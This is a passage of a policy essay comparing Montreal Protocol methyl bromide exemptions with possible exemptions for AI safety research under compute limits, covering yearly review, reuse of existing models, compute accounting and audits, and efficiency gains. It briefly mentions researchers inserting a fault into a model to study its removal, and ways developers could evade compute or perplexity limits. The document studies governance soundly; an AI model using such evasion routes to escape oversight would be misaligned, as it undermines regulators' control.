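Critical-use exemptions lapsed when governments stopped applying, while quarantine use continued even where good substitutes existed. This is a reason to grant exemptions for safety research one year at a time. If reviewers found each year that a tenth of the remaining exempt work no longer needed an exemption, the 10 units in the example would fall to 5.9 in five years without a vote to abolish the exemption.

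Yearly renewal makes long projects difficult. A laboratory might not hire people or rent chips for a three-year study if it could lose permission after one year, and researchers might choose quick experiments over slower but more important ones. A government could approve the whole study but set a date for each large training run, after which permission for that run expires.

Canada and Australia each renewed their exemptions at nearly the same amount for a decade, which also gives opponents of yearly review a good argument. Yearly review seems to have achieved more when reviewers asked for something new, as MBTOC did when it demanded an updated plan from Canada. Reviewers of a compute exemption could similarly require a safety laboratory to report whether smaller models had become good enough for its work.

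### Existing models first

*Decision XVII/9* of the Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol repeated the rule that methyl bromide users should draw on stocks. An equivalent rule for AI would require researchers to study an existing model before training another.

Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 existing models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025, many of which anyone can download. Their draft would still allow up to 10²³ operations of further training on such models, so researchers could insert a fault into one and test ways to remove it. The rule of drawing on existing stocks suits AI better than it suited methyl bromide, because studying a model does not use it up.

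Requiring applicants to prove that they need an exemption is hardest on researchers whose subject is new. A fault may appear only in larger models or in those trained by recent methods, and an applicant can't always show this without training such a model. Reviewers could accept a trend across several smaller models as evidence instead of demanding proof.

A second difficulty is that a company may keep its best model private. The EPA distinguished existing stocks of methyl bromide from available ones, and the company could likewise say that its model exists but isn't available to outsiders. An independent laboratory would then need an exemption to train a model like the one the company already had. A government could make access for outside researchers a condition of the company's own exemptions.

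### Public reporting

Secrecy about American stocks of methyl bromide weakened the early review of critical uses. Later applicants had to report their stocks in an agreed format, a requirement that *Decision XXVI/6* restated. A compute exemption would need reporting at least as thorough, covering who used the exemption, how much compute they used, what they used it for, and what happened to the model.

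Dean and Larsen want companies to publish how they divide their compute, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and a check by an outside auditor. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every restriction on AI research depends on such reports, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors.

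Auditors can test the reports in two ways. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes compute accounting, in which the uses that a company declares should add up to nearly all the computing that sensors detect at its data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that inspectors could repeat part of a declared job at a data centre that both sides trust. It also describes small groups of chips whose connections are too slow for use in a large training run. Researchers could use these for modest experiments with less paperwork, since the hardware would prevent the main abuse of an exemption.

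These checks can establish how much computing took place and whether a declared job ran, but not whether the job was safety research. Publishing more detail could help settle that, but the AI Futures Project notes that companies might then keep their best code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing it, which would make the results less relevant to the most important models. The project's proposal would let researchers ask auditors to keep specific details secret, as long as any advance in capabilities still became public.

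### Where the comparison with methyl bromide fails

The small amounts of methyl bromide left at the end of the critical-use exemption, such as Canada's last 2.85 tonnes, could not have damaged the ozone layer much, since each tonne does its damage only once. But a single exempt training run could produce the very model that the compute limit was meant to prevent, and that model could then run on thousands of machines or be stolen and copied. A compute exemption therefore needs a separate limit on the largest run and rules on what happens to the model, as well as a cap on total exempt compute.

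The amount of compute needed for a given result also changes quickly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years, the capped 10 units in the example would achieve what 2,430 units achieve today:

10 × 3⁵ = 2,430

The government would have to cut the cap to about 0.04 units to keep the exempt work equally powerful. MBTOC lowered its maximum doses as better plastic film reduced the gas needed, but far more slowly than this. The draft treaty would let its technical body change a threshold immediately for 30 days, and would restrict research into more efficient training. Restricting that research might slow the efficiency gains, but it could also restrict safety researchers who work on training methods.

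OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Such a limit would automatically account for better methods in the first stage of training. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) argues that the measure looks useful but is open to manipulation. For instance, a developer could build a very capable model that scored worse because it never used the letter Z. Pachocki acknowledges that the measure misses advances made later in training.

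Secrecy would also be a greater obstacle for AI than for methyl bromide. MBTOC could compare a nomination with published field trials and with farms in other countries, but the most important AI experiments may exist only inside one company. Scher and colleagues would give inspectors supervised access to code and data, forbid them to remove any, and treat refusal of access as grounds for denying permission. They also accept that military and intelligence data centres might need less intrusive checks, although outsiders would find it especially hard to tell safety research from other work there.

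The Parties wanted critical uses to end, but a government that limits compute to make AI safer would want safety research to continue and perhaps grow. A shrinking exemption would therefore not always be a sign of success.

### If the exemption is too narrow

An exemption that excluded all mixed work could stop research that the limit was supposed to allow time for. *SafeWork-R1*, for example, reports that improving a model's general capability can also help it with safety tasks. Safety researchers also increasingly rely on capable models as assistants. IFP, an American policy group, cites an open-ended safety project in which Anthropic's models achieved a 97 percent improvement in performance, while two human researchers achieved 23 percent in a similar amount of time. The AI Futures Project has proposed barring companies from using models less than about nine months old for AI research.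 It would prefer to exempt safety research, but would drop the exemption if it proved too complicated or too easy to abuse. IFP's evidence suggests that dropping it could slow safety research significantly.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) uses an economic model to estimate how much additional safety research could reduce the chance of catastrophe. In the model, a company divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. When the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, reduces it to 51 percent. When the starting chance is 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. These figures depend on assumptions about how well safety research works, which nobody knows. Still, the timing matters for the design of an exemption, because a cap that stayed at 10 units every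 year might be too low at the start.

Gan also finds that committing compute to safety work before anyone knows how well it will work has little downside, unless that work also advances capability. The case for a generous exemption therefore depends on how well its rules exclude work that advances capability.

The limit itself would make up for some of the research that a narrow exemption prevented. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use and study the systems at each level before better ones replace them. Slower development would give them more time with the models they already have. It would not help researchers who needed a model above the limit, for whom a slow or hostile review could amount to a ban.
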